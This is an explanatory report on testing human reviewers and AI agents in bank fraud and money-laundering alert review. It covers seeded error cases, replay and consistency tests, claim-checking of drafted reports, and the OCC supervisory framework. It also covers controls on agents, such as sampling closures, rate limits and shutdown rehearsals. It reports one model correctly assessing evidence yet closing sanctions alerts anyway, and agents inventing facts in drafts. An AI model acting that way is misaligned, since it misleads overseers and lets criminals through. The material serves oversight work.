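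The score made the analysts less accurate in the first experiment and more accurate in the second. The drop in 2021 was significant only by a lenient standard (p = 0.08), and accuracy of 51% is close to what guessing would achieve when half of the purchases are fraudulent. Analysts used to a fraud rate of about 15% may also have approved too many purchases in a sample where the rate was 50%. The second experiment is better evidence of what happens at work, but the analysts in it still caught fewer than half of the frauds, whichever version of the display they used.

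Accuracy is a poor measure here. With a fraud rate of 15%, an analyst who approved everything would be 85% accurate, more than the real analysts were, but would catch no fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured the share of possible revenue that the retailer lost through wrong decisions. In their formula, missing a fraud costs three times the purchase price, and refusing an honest customer costs 0.8 times the price. An honest purchase is worth four times its price because the customer may return. The analysts lost 9.5% of possible revenue with the data alone and 8.9% with the score, but the difference was not significant.

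The same weights allow a rough comparison with no review. If frauds and honest purchases had the same average price, approving everything would have lost (0.15 × 3) ÷ (0.85 × 4), or about 13%. The analysts therefore seem to have prevented about a third of that loss, although they missed half the frauds. The study did not test the model alone with a single cut-off, so it does not show whether the analysts did better than the model would have.

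The score saved 28 seconds per purchase. Most of this probably came from the drop in escalations from 5.9% to 2.2%, because the researchers counted each escalation as an extra 600 seconds. The standard explanations reduced the time saving and did not significantly improve decisions, but they made analysts more confident. Analysts were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, and of 27% to 36% with an explanation. Investigators may therefore tell their bank that explanations help even when their decisions are no better.

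These results come from three analysts at one retailer and may not apply elsewhere. The analysts also saw the displays in a fixed order, so practice or boredom could explain some of the differences. Each display in the second experiment included only about 75 frauds, so even the fall from 49% caught to about 40% with explanations could be due to chance. Fraud analysts decide in about a minute, while a money laundering investigator may spend hours on a case.

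### Automation bias and the limits of combining people with AI

Automation bias can cause a reviewer to follow a wrong recommendation, or overlook a problem because the software did not flag it. The Feedzai experiments do not measure this bias directly, because the researchers did not plant wrong scores to see whether analysts would reject them.

Studies from other fields give some idea of what to expect. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses occurred mainly in tasks where people had to choose between options, as investigators do. Combinations tended to do better than either partner alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more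 accurate. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has improved greatly since, so cases where the AI is more accurate may now be more common.

A reviewer can make decisions less accurate by overriding good software. Suppose the software is right about 90% of cases, and a reviewer overrides it in 10% of them. Accuracy rises to 100% if she overrides exactly the cases the software got wrong, but falls to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) if she picks cases at random. When there are only two possible decisions, overriding improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. A bank might accept a lower share when the reviewer is flagging cases the software cleared, since missing a launderer is usually worse than investigating an honest customer.

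*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether people correct unfair AI recommendations. About 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. The invented bank's model raises 2.8 times as many false alarms per transaction for customers born abroad. Hiring and lending are different from looking for crime, but the study suggests that the bank should not expect investigators to remove that difference by themselves, especially since each of them sees one case at a time and not the pattern.

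### Can human oversight make a bad system acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies public policy on algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can point to the human reviewer instead of showing that the system is fit for its purpose. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on a front-line employee who had little power over the system.

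Green wrote about governments, but a bank could make the same mistake. Suppose a manager at the invented bank knows that a vendor's model is weak on importers and buys it anyway, because "an investigator looks at every alert". The investigators then have to compensate for a fault they did not choose and may not have been told about. They cannot compensate at all when the model fails to alert on an importer.

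One reply is that decisions may be worse without the reviewer. In the second Feedzai experiment, analysts who missed half the frauds still seem to have saved the retailer money. Another is that human review can be valuable for reasons other than accuracy. A customer has the right under the EU regulation to challenge the closure of her account, and to do so she needs somebody who can listen to her and reverse the decision. Neither reply justifies a bank buying a model it knows is faulty.

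Green would keep people involved, but he would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that people can oversee it as planned, before relying on their oversight. This seems a reasonable standard for banks too. A bank would then test its reviewers as it tests its other controls, and if it has not measured how many errors they catch, it should not use their presence as a reason to relax its tests of the model.

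### Placing known errors among real cases

A seeded case is a test case with a known answer that the bank places unannounced among real work. Airports do the same with software that adds images of fictional weapons to X-ray scans of luggage.

Suppose the invented bank's software now recommends closing or escalating each alert, and an investigator accepts or rejects the recommendation. During one quarter, the bank adds 60 seeded cases to about 6,000 real alerts. In each seeded case, the software recommends closing the case even though the file contains enough evidence for a report. The investigators reject the recommendation in 45 of the 60 cases, so they catch 75% of the seeded errors.

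Sixty cases leave considerable uncertainty. The Wilson interval, which Huyut also uses for the error rates of language models, works well for shares like this one:

95% interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught (0.75), n is the number of cases (60), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 63% to 84%. The reviewers clearly failed if the bank had set a minimum of 90%, but the result is inconclusive if the minimum was 80%. Narrowing the margin to five percentage points either way would take about 290 cases. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger than the formula gives, because each investigator decides several of the cases and a few careless people could account for most of the misses.

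The bank should therefore be cautious about judging individuals. With ten investigators, each sees six seeded cases on average. Someone who catches four of the six has a catch rate of 67%, with an interval from 30% to 90%. Looking at which errors people miss is more useful. Suppose they catch 28 of 30 errors when the evidence is on the first screen, but only 17 of 30 when it is in a linked account. The bank should then probably display linked accounts more clearly, since disciplining the investigators would achieve little.

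To build a seeded case, the bank can start from an old case that led to a well-founded report and change the names, dates and amounts. Two senior investigators should agree on the answer beforehand. The account needs an ordinary history, because staff soon learn to recognise test customers by their newly opened accounts. As with test transactions, the bank has to mark the case so that nobody reports it to the authorities, and a member of the test team has to answer if the investigator tries to contact the customer. Staff should know that the programme exists but not which cases belong to it.

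The bank also needs seeded cases in which the recommendation is right. Otherwise, an investigator who rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score. Some should be harmless alerts that the software correctly recommends closing, and others should be suspicious alerts that it correctly recommends escalating.

To measure automation bias, the bank can randomly show investigators another 60 comparable errors without a recommendation. Suppose they catch 54 of these, or 90%. The wrong recommendation then seems to reduce the share they catch by 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 28. If they had caught 75% with or without the recommendation, automation bias would probably not be the problem, and they might need better training or more time.

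Seeded cases cover only the errors the test team has thought of. If real errors are subtler than the seeded ones, the true catch rate is below 75%. The bank can reduce this problem by basing new seeded cases on errors it discovers later through complaints, police requests or below-the-line testing.

### Blind second reviews and first judgements

In a blind second review, another investigator decides a real case without seeing the first decision. She should not see the software's recommendation either. Otherwise, a wrong recommendation may lead both investigators to the same wrong decision, and the bank will mistake their agreement for accuracy.

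Simple agreement also looks better than it is when most cases are harmless. Suppose two investigators each judge 15% of alerts suspicious, but choose them at random. They will still agree on 74.5% of alerts (0.85² + 0.15²). A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In the earlier double-labelling example, the two investigators agreed on 92 of 100 alerts. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.745) ÷ 0.255, or 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Jesus and colleagues used a related version of kappa for three analysts. It fell from 0.41 to −0.02 when the analysts were shown the model's score, but only about 25 purchases in each group went to all three analysts, so the fall may be largely due to chance.

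Another method is to have the investigator read the file and record a decision before seeing the software's recommendation. She can then change her mind. Suppose the bank does this for 200 cases with known answers. Investigators are right about 160 at first. After seeing the recommendation, they correct 24 mistakes but abandon ten right decisions, and finish with 174. The software helps overall, but the bank can study the ten cases in which investigators switched to a wrong answer. The bank could not have identified the corrections or the new errors if investigators had seen the recommendation from the start.

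This method takes more time, so a bank would normally use it on a sample. It also has a weakness in transaction monitoring, because an investigator who receives an alert already knows that the model found something unusual. To hide that, the bank has to mix in transactions that did not raise an alert, as it does for below-the-line testing.

### Reading override rates with time per case

The override rate is the share of the model's recommendations that reviewers reject. It needs no test cases, so a bank can calculate it every week, but it is hard to interpret on its own. If reviewers reject 40 of 2,000 recommendations, or 2%, the model may have been wrong 40 times and the reviewers caught every error, or it may have been wrong 400 times and they caught one in ten. A low rate can result from an excellent model or from inattentive reviewers, and a high rate from a bad model or from reviewers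 who distrust a good one.

Seeded cases help to separate these explanations. Suppose they show that investigators catch 75% of wrong recommendations and mistakenly reject 1% of right ones. The expected override rate is then:

Override rate = 0.75 × software's error rate + 0.01 × (1 − software's error rate)

If investigators rejected 50 of March's 2,000 recommendations, the override rate was 2.5%, and solving the equation gives an error rate of about 2%, or about 40 wrong recommendations. Investigators caught 30 of those errors and missed ten, and they also rejected about 20 correct recommendations. The estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as seeded ones. If investigators caught only half of the real errors, the software was wrong about 61 times and they missed about 31 of those errors.

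Time per case is another clue. If an investigator accepts 99% of recommendations and typically spends 40 seconds on a file with several pages of transactions, she cannot have read most of it. The same acceptance rate is more reassuring if she spends 30 minutes and opens the linked accounts. Time alone proves little, because an experienced investigator can quickly dismiss a familiar false alarm, and a file may stay open while nobody is working on it. The bank should compare times for similar cases and check which documents investigators opened.

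The bank should also check whether it has enough staff for careful review. If ten investigators each work 150 hours a month, they have 45 minutes for each of the 2,000 alerts. If the bank cuts the team to two because the software now summarises the files, they have nine minutes. If managers then reward investigators for clearing the queue, they can expect a lower override rate, whether or not the software has improved.

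## Testing language models and agents that investigate alerts

The drift and error tests described so far were mostly designed for models that score transactions. Banks have also begun to use large language models, software that learns from huge amounts of text and generates written answers, for parts of the investigator's work. An agent is a language model that can also use tools, such as an account search, and chooses its next step based on each result.

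Suppose the invented bank gives such an agent the alert on the importer. The agent reads her account history, looks up her new supplier and arranges the payments in a timeline. It then drafts a suspicious activity report for an investigator to check, or closes the alert. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (2026) describes all of these uses except closing alerts, and says a model can also turn an investigator's plain-language question into a database query. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (2026) presents an agent for a narrower job, searching the news for signs that a customer is involved in crime.

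A language model can give different answers when given the same file twice, and its vendor can replace it without the bank's involvement. The model can also write a convincing account that includes an invented fact (a hallucination), such as a phone call to the importer that never took place.

### Error rates in public tests

Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, tested whether language models can clear sanctions alerts. The test used the UK and EU sanctions lists and 12,200 invented customers, 1,200 of whom were people on the lists with their names respelled or their birth dates slightly altered. Name-matching software raised the alerts. Three freely downloadable models then decided whether to close each alert under a written policy. The policy allowed them to close an alert only if the customer's birth date clearly conflicted with the list or the two names were actually different. For comparison,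 Huyut also applied a simple rule that closed only the alerts with a conflicting birth date.

| Method | Innocent customers escalated per 1,000 screened | Listed people missed, original data | Listed people missed, faulty records removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 24.4 | 20 of 1,117 | 0 of 1,097 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16.9 | 21 of 1,117 | 21 of 1,097 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 7.0 | 25 of 1,117 | 24 of 1,097 |
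| Gemma 4 31B | 0.6 | 17 of 1,117 | 17 of 1,097 |

Before the test, Huyut set a safety condition that a model's miss rate had to be less than two percentage points above the rule's, allowing for chance. All three models passed, but only because of an error in the data. The program that slightly altered birth dates had given 21 listed people dates that conflicted with the list. The rule correctly closed the alerts on these people, but the test counted the closures as misses. Without the faulty records, the rule missed nobody and no model met the condition.

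The models failed in different ways. DeepSeek treated small date differences as conflicts, contrary to the policy. Gemma mostly mistook reordered or misspelled names for different names. In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen assessed the name and date correctly but closed the alert anyway.

The name-matching software missed more listed people than any of the models did. It raised no alert on 83 of the 1,200, mostly because it failed to recognise Turkish spellings of Arabic names. A bank that tests only the language model would overlook the largest source of missed matches.

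These customers were invented. Huyut also used mid-sized models with their reasoning mode switched off, so stronger models may do better. The code and customer data are public, so others can repeat the test.

*OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) is a public benchmark for a related task, deciding whether two records describe the same person or organisation. According to Huyut, language models outperformed a rule-based matcher on it, and their errors mostly involved names written in different scripts and small discrepancies such as dates one day apart. *OpenSanctions Pairs* stresses the practical difference between an F1 of 91% and one of 99%. If precision and recall are equal, a matcher with an F1 of 91% misses nine in every 100 true matches, while one with 99% misses one. F1 weights missed matches and false matches equally, but for a bank, letting a sanctioned person through is much worse than a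 false match.

Public tests on money laundering have used artificial or unusual cases. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) built a system for sorting alerts in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, and evaluated it on synthetic data, according to Huyut. They conclude that such systems can support investigators without making decisions harder to trace. *AMLBench* (2026) tests agents on real cryptocurrency cases, such as the theft from the exchange Bybit. Success at tracing stolen cryptocurrency is weak evidence that an agent can decide whether an importer deliberately split her cash deposits, because the tasks are rather different.

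Developers' claims about their own products need separate treatment. *Co-Investigator AI* describes a system that drafts suspicious activity reports, and says that a second agent checks each draft and "ensures consistently high-quality SAR narratives". This is a description of the design, not a measured error rate. Huyut also mentions ARIA, a system that clears watchlist matches. Its developers reported both kinds of error, but on private data that outsiders cannot check. A bank should ask a vendor for its miss rate as well as its time savings, and measure both on its own cases.

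### Why one validation before launch is not enough

Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly they choose each word. Even at zero, where a model always picks the likeliest next word, the same question often produces different answers. This happens because vendors process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch slightly changes the arithmetic. One different word early in an answer can then change everything after it.

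In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) cite an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. They ran five models on three financial tasks, 16 times under each condition. Two small models gave identical answers every time at temperature zero. The largest, GPT-OSS-120B, did so in only 12.5% of runs, with a 95% interval of 3.5% to 36%.

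The researchers work for IBM, which makes one of the two small models. They recommend small models for all regulated tasks, which is more than their evidence supports. Their main measure counts two answers as different if a single character differs, even if both reach the same conclusion. A model that closed every alert with the same sentence would score 100%. The tests covered answering questions about company filings, writing database queries and summarising, but not investigating alerts.

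A bank that ran each test case once before launch would not know how often the decisions change between runs. The system may also be different six months later, because the vendor may update the model, or the bank's own staff may reword the instructions, revise the policy document the agent reads or connect a new database. Even if the model stays the same, faults in the software around it can change the output. Khatchadourian and Franco cite a 2025 fault at Anthropic that caused its model Claude to produce random anomalies.

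The bank may not know which companies' models it depends on. According to the National Law Review, many software suppliers build their products on another company's model. An update to that model can change the bank's results, and the bank remains responsible for them even though it has no contract with the company that made the update.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

US regulators left generative AI and agents out of SR 26-2, their April 2026 guidance on model risk. On 4 November 2026, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54) introduced a framework for evaluating banks' use of these systems. The US government adopted "super intelligence" as its new name for artificial intelligence after an executive order, and the term does not imply that a system is cleverer than people.

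The framework is for the OCC's examiners and creates no requirements for banks. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Law firms nevertheless advise banks to prepare for the questions it raises. They earn money from such preparation, but the advice seems sensible because examiners can still criticise weak controls under existing rules. The law on reporting suspicious activity also applies whether a person or an agent closes the alert.

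The main principle is that controls should become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however advanced the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. At the invented bank, an agent that can close alerts therefore needs stricter controls than one that drafts reports, even if both use the same model.

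Examiners can place each use of AI in one of four tiers. They consider the decision's consequences and whether the bank can reverse it, the impact on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the data's sensitivity, how well the bank can explain the output, and who supplies the system. In Tier 4, the lowest, people control the system and no customer or financial data are exposed, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). In Tier 1, the most critical, the system has significant autonomy and could affect customers or finances. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) lists the OCC's examples, including real-time credit decisions in Tier 1 and an agent's messages to customers in Tier 2.

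On these criteria, the bank's report-drafting tool probably does not belong in Tier 4, because it reads customers' records. An agent that closes alerts no person has read would be nearer to Tier 1. The bank can reopen an alert that was wrongly closed, but only if somebody notices the mistake. According to the National Law Review, examiners are also likely to look closely at systems that release payments held for suspected fraud.

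The OCC also distinguishes between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the choice depends on the possible consequences, the system's autonomy and the number of decisions. Either reviewer may need expertise, information, time and the authority to stop the system. The OCC recognises that approving large numbers of outputs can weaken oversight, which fits the research on automation bias.

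The OCC suggests that performance monitoring track rare but harmful events as well as averages. An agent that decides 99% of alerts correctly may still close the only alert about terrorist finance. The suggested tests include deliberately trying to mislead the system and using one language model to grade another's output. Higher-risk uses may justify more rigorous tests.

### What supervisors ask, and doubts about human review

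US examiners were asking about these systems months before the framework appeared. In June 2026, CNA reported, citing three unnamed people, that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks during routine examinations to map their use of AI in areas such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. Examiners asked whether a tool could reach data beyond its authorised limits, who had authority to shut it down, how vendors supervised their subcontractors and how the bank would leave a vendor after a security breach. They were gathering information and did not prescribe answers. The OCC did not respond to the report and the Fed declined to comment.

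In the UK, the doubts are more about whether people can supervise agents at all. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a meeting of bankers, technology companies and academics on 9 February. Members noted that keeping a human in the loop may become harder as firms adopt agents and move them from the back office into market-facing work. One suggested that errors may become difficult to detect as AI use grows, so firms may have to monitor the parts of a system in real time instead of its outputs. The members spoke for themselves, and the Bank states that their views do not indicate its future policy.

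A separate summary by the Bank of England (2026) covers three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025. Several participants thought that, as generative AI and agents spread, firms could not keep validating models in the traditional way, by understanding how inputs lead to outputs. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what systems may do. This summary is probably the basis for the February headline, reported by Jakubowski, that the human-in-the-loop model was "breaking down", though the Bank wrote more mildly that agents had "challenged" the concept.

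At the consortium's next meeting, in June, members observed that firms relied widely on human review, although it might not be practical everywhere (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). They suggested more exercises in which staff work through possible failures in advance. Neither set of minutes gives figures on how many errors reviewers miss, so these are informed opinions. A bank can measure how many errors its own staff miss by using seeded cases.

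### Replaying closed cases after every change

In a replay, the bank runs a new version of the agent on old cases and compares its decisions with the current version's. Suppose the vendor offers the invented bank a new model. The bank draws 400 past alerts at random and runs both versions on them. It gives them copies of the case files as they stood when each alert was first investigated, because a live search might find a conviction that nobody knew about then.

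| | New version escalates | New version closes |
|---|---|---|
| Current version escalates | 58 | 10 |
| Current version closes | 2 | 330 |

The versions disagree on 12 alerts. If they behaved alike apart from random variation, each of these alerts would be equally likely to move in either direction, as in 12 tosses of a coin. Of the 4,096 possible sequences of 12 tosses, 79 have two heads or fewer. That is 1.9%, and counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles it:

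p = 2 × 79 ÷ 4,096 = 0.039

This is the exact McNemar test, and Huyut uses a one-sided version of it. A p-value of about 0.04 is fairly good evidence that the new version closes more alerts. The calculation is valid only if the bank chose the alerts without regard to the agent's earlier decisions. If the bank had picked only alerts that the current version had escalated, and compared the new version's decisions with those earlier ones, every change would have been from escalating to closing, even if the model were identical.

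Somebody has to read the 10 alerts that the new version would close, whatever the p-value. The test shows whether the new version tends to close more alerts, but not whether any particular closure is right. If 10 alerts had moved in each direction, p would have been 1 and the number of escalations would have stayed the same, yet the new version might have closed alerts on 10 launderers. Or the current version might be escalating all 10 needlessly, and then the new version is better.

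Senior investigators therefore read all 12 files without knowing which version made which decision. Suppose they find that six of the 10 should have been escalated and that one of the other two was rightly escalated. The new version then misses six suspicious cases that the old one caught, and catches one that the old one missed. Six in 400 is 1.5%, or about 30 of the bank's 2,000 monthly alerts, with a 95% interval of 11 to 65. Since the bank normally finds 300 suspicious cases a month, it would miss about a tenth of them. The bank should reject the update, or at least not let the new version close alerts.

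Because the replay compares the two versions with each other, it can't reveal errors that both make. The bank can find some of those by checking both versions against the investigators' original decisions. A replay can also miss rare faults. If an update causes an error in one decision in 200, there is a 13% chance that none of the 400 alerts will show it. The bank should therefore add a fixed set of well-documented cases for each serious type of crime, and keep some of them hidden from the staff who write the agent's instructions.

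Test cases can contain mistakes too. Huyut discovered the faulty birth dates because the simple rule made 20 errors when it should have made none. Banks can do the same check with little effort by running a simple rule on their test cases and investigating any unexpected failures.

The bank should repeat the replay after any change to the model, its instructions, its tools or the documents it reads. It should also run a smaller fixed set of cases every week, in case the vendor changes something without notice. The cost depends on how many tokens (words or parts of words) the model processes, which varies widely by task. Each sanctions alert in Huyut's test took about 700 tokens, so 400 alerts would take fewer than 300,000. In *AMLBench*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used 7.13 million tokens on the Bybit case alone. For long investigations, the bank may have to replay fewer cases and choose them more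 carefully.

### Running the same case again

A consistency test runs the same version of the agent on the same alerts many times. The invented bank might run 100 alerts 10 times each and count how many get the same decision every time. If eight get mixed decisions, the agent's answer on those depends partly on chance, and similar alerts should go to an investigator.

Two runs on the same alert are too few to show whether an agent's decision is stable. If the agent closes the alert in 90% of runs, two runs will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and the bank will think the decision is stable. Ten runs will all agree only 35% of the time.

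The bank should also record how the agent reached its decision. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 recorded runs on artificial compliance and data tasks. In one set-up for the data tasks, the agent reached the same decision in every run on 84% of cases, but used its tools in the same order on only 26%. In some compliance cases, the agent used the same tools in the same order but reached different decisions.

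It is often harmless for the agent to run its searches in a different order. But suppose it closes the importer's alert in all 10 runs and checks her linked accounts in only six. The decision looks stable, even though in four runs the agent made it without evidence that might have changed it. The bank could use ordinary software to block any closure until the agent has searched the linked accounts.

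### Checking each claim against the file

A tester checks a draft report for invented facts by splitting it into separate claims and looking for each one in the case file. A claim like "The customer deposited $9,500 in cash on 3 March" is easy to verify, but the tester can verify "She could not explain the payment" only if the file shows that somebody asked her about it.

A small error rate per claim can lead to errors in many reports. If 3% of claims are false and errors are independent, a report with 25 claims has a 53% chance of containing at least one false claim (1 − 0.97²⁵). The bank should therefore measure the share of reports with a serious error as well as the share of false claims.

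Software can automatically compare amounts, dates and account numbers with the records, and it should require exact matches. Khatchadourian and Franco allow numbers to differ by 5%, following accounting practice, but a change of only 3%, from $9,800 to $10,100, moves a cash deposit across the $10,000 US reporting threshold.

Omissions are harder to find than false statements. Even if every sentence about the importer is true, the report will mislead if it omits the invoice she sent. Torres and colleagues require the model to cite a source for its claims and to list opposing and missing evidence separately from the evidence that supports its conclusion. They also make small changes to a case and check whether the recommendation and the reasons change sensibly. For example, a tester could reduce the importer's two cash deposits from $9,500 to $950. If the agent still wrote that she was avoiding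 the $10,000 threshold, it would not be using the evidence properly.

A second language model can do much of the checking, as in *Co-Investigator AI*, but it may miss the same errors as the first. The bank can test the second model by inserting 50 false claims into accurate drafts and counting how many it finds.

### Sampling the alerts that the agent closes

Investigators can notice a needless escalation but not a wrong closure, so Huyut recommends drawing the sample for human review from the closures.

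Suppose the agent closes 1,200 of the invented bank's 2,000 monthly alerts. Investigators review a random sample of 300 closures and find no mistakes. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate still extends to about 1.2%, so the agent could be wrongly closing about 15 alerts a month. Investigators can also review closures that are more likely to be wrong, such as those the agent decided differently on a second run, but the bank should exclude these extra reviews when it estimates the error rate from the random sample.

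Qwen's mistakes are a reason to check every closure. Software can compare the agent's stated findings with its decision and send the alert to a person if they conflict. Reviewers of the sample should decide each case from its file before they read the agent's explanation. If they read only the explanation, they could approve a sound analysis without noticing that the decision is wrong.

### Testing the power to stop the agent

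An agent can do a lot of damage before anybody reacts. The slowest model in Huyut's test typically took 9.4 seconds per alert, with 12 alerts running at once. At that speed, it would process the invented bank's 2,000 monthly alerts in about 26 minutes. If the manager authorized to stop it is in an hour-long meeting, it could finish the month's alerts before she hears of the problem.

The bank should rehearse shutting down the agent, preferably at an inconvenient time. A tester reports a fictional fault, and the employee on duty switches the agent off. The tester measures how long this takes, confirms that the agent can no longer close alerts or use its tools, and checks that half-finished cases return to the investigators' queue. The bank also needs to identify all alerts the agent has closed since the fault began so that it can reopen them.

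Limits on an agent's speed and authority reduce the harm it can do before someone stops it. A bank could let the agent close at most 100 alerts a day and wait 24 hours before each closure takes effect. A program could also pause the agent if it closes an unusually high share of alerts. The National Law Review lists rate limits, automatic circuit breakers and tested fallback processes among the controls in the OCC's framework.

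Stopping an agent can cause harm too. Members of the Bank of England's consortium worried that a kill switch might impede payments across the financial system. If the invented bank's agent clears sanctions matches, lawful payments will start to queue as soon as it stops. Stopping an agent that investigates money-laundering alerts only creates a backlog at first, but US banks still have to meet the deadline for filing reports. The rehearsal should therefore last long enough to show whether the remaining investigators can handle the extra work, which at the invented bank would be 1,200 alerts a month.
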